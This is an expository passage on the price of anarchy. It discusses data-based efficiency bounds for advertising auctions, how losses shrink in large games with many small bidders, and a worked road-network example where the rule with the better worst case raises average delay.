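The last two columns differ because Roughgarden's theorem that two parallel roads can be as bad as any network relies on the unrealistic detour. Benita and colleagues prove that the network's layout matters once drivers ignore such detours. The bounds are still worst cases, and they leave out the roughly one-fifth of commuters who consider longer routes.

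### Losses in an advertising auction

Measuring the loss in an auction is harder, because nobody can observe the bidders' values. Hoy, Nekipelov and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Efficiency Guarantees from Data*, avoid estimating the values. They assume that the observed bids come from some Bayes–Nash equilibrium with independent values, and take the worst ratio over the much smaller family of values and equilibria that could have produced those bids.

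For a first-price auction, they refine the usual smoothness argument with data on how high the rival bids really are. For each bidder, take the average of the highest rival bid. Let μ be the largest of these averages divided by the average revenue. Every equilibrium that fits the data then reaches at least a share

(1 − e^(−μ))/μ

of the optimal welfare. The highest rival bid never exceeds the highest bid, so μ is at most 1, and the share is at least the usual 63%. If the data give μ = ½, the share rises to 79%.

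Hoy and colleagues extended this to Microsoft's BingAds, where advertisers bid for ranked slots beside search results and pay per click roughly the lowest bid that would have kept their slot. They re-simulated one week of auctions for eleven search phrases with every bid each advertiser could have made instead, to see how many clicks the advertiser would have received and at what price.

For nine of the eleven phrases, the guaranteed share of the optimal welfare was between 78% and 83%, a ratio of at most 1.28. For the other two it was 51% and 32%. The 51% and 32% are lower bounds, so those two auctions may have gone well, but the bids are not enough to rule out that they went badly. Hoy and colleagues give the average as approximately 80%, which fits the nine, but the mean of all eleven is 73%. Without data, the known worst-case guarantee is about 34% if the scores that rank the advertisers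 match their click rates, and there is no guarantee if they differ, because the price of anarchy of this auction is then unbounded.

### Many small players

In some families, the loss shrinks as the number of players grows. *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games* (Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues, 2015) studies affine congestion games in which n drivers each control 1/n of a fixed amount of traffic. As n grows, the price of anarchy falls from 5/2 towards 4/3, its value when each driver controls a negligible share of the traffic.

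Their main example is the uniform-price auction, which sells many identical units at one price, the highest losing bid. Bidders can gain by asking for less than they want in order to keep that price down. If a single bid hardly affects the price, this temptation should vanish, but a large number of bidders is not enough to ensure it. Suppose n bidders compete for n units, and each wants up to two. Each bidder draws two values at random between 2 and 3, and values the first unit at the higher and the second at the lower. It is an equilibrium for everyone to bid truthfully for one unit and zero for the other:

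- Everybody wins one unit, and the price is zero.
- A bidder who wanted a second unit would have to outbid somebody's first bid, which is at least 2.
- The price of both units would then be at least 2, so the bidder would pay at least 4 more for a unit worth at most 3.

Average welfare per bidder is 2.67 at this equilibrium. The best allocation gives about 2.75, so the ratio is about 1.03. The loss is small, but it does not shrink as the number of bidders grows, because a single extra bid can always move the price from 0 to 2.

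To remove it, Feldman and colleagues assume that each bidder has a small fixed probability of not showing up. Nobody then knows how many bids it takes to win, and in a large market one more bid hardly changes the expected price. If the supply of each good grows with the number of bidders, n, and each bidder wants only a limited number of units of each good, equilibrium welfare approaches the optimum, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This holds even if several goods are sold in separate auctions and complement one another. Without these assumptions, the worst-case ratio for such auctions grows at least like the square root of the number of goods.

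The right kind of uncertainty depends on the mechanism. In another auction they study, bidders ask for bundles of up to d items, and the auction accepts the highest bids first. Uncertain attendance is not enough here, because one absent bidder can set off a chain of changes. With uncertain supply, the price of anarchy approaches d, so in general some loss remains. In the game of Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, the loss grows when agents and links increase together.

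### When the better worst case is the worse rule

If the worst game is rare, a designer who ranks mechanisms by it can choose the wrong one. Take again the roads with delays x and 1 + y/4, with and without the rule that makes the first road's delay jump to 1.65 once its traffic exceeds 0.85. Suppose traffic is 3.5 on busy days and 1 on quiet days.

| Traffic | Optimal total delay | No change | With the jump |
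|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 (ratio 1.25) | 0.88 (ratio 1.10) |
| 3.5 | 5.05 | 5.25 (ratio 1.04) | 5.78 (ratio 1.14) |
| Worst case over all traffic | | 1.25 | 1.157 |

If 19 days in 20 are busy, average total delay is 5.04 without the jump and 5.53 with it. The rule with the jump has the better worst case, but here it increases average delay by about 10%. It lowers total delay by 0.12 on a quiet day and raises it by 0.53 on a busy one, so it reduces the average only if more than about 81% of days are quiet.

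Part of the problem is that the ratio measures waste relative to the optimal total delay. Without the jump, selfish driving wastes exactly 0.2 units of total delay at every traffic level from 1 upwards, so the ratio is highest at 1 only because the optimal total is smallest there. With the jump, it wastes 0.73 units at a traffic level of 3.5. A designer who cares about total hours lost should leave these roads unchanged, unless traffic is usually light.

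Ranked by worst case, the BingAds auction falls below every format with a finite price of anarchy, although Hoy and colleagues used its data to guarantee a good result for most of the phrases they studied. The uniform-price auction has a ratio of 2.19 even if nobody overbids on average, but that number does not show that it is nearly efficient in large markets. Neither study tested another format on the same bidders, so they do not show that another auction would have done worse.

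Often the designer can fix the ranking by changing the family. A designer who knows that traffic never falls below 2 can take the supremum only over levels of at least 2. The price of anarchy is then 1.09 without the jump and still about 1.15 with it, so the worst case and the ordinary case give the same ranking. This works only if the assumption about traffic holds, and the price of anarchy over the wider family measures how much is at risk if it fails.

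The better worst case deserves more weight when nobody can say how often each game will arise, for example because the rule is new or will stay in force for decades. It also deserves more weight when somebody can choose the game, since a bidder who profits from a bad equilibrium may work to bring it about, which makes its past frequency a poor predictor. The same is true when good outcomes at other times cannot make up for a loss, such as when a link fails under overload.

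The protection has no downside if busy days bring 10 units of traffic instead of 3.5. The jump has no effect once traffic reaches 4.25, so the two rules perform identically on those days, and the jump still cuts total delay by 12% on quiet days.
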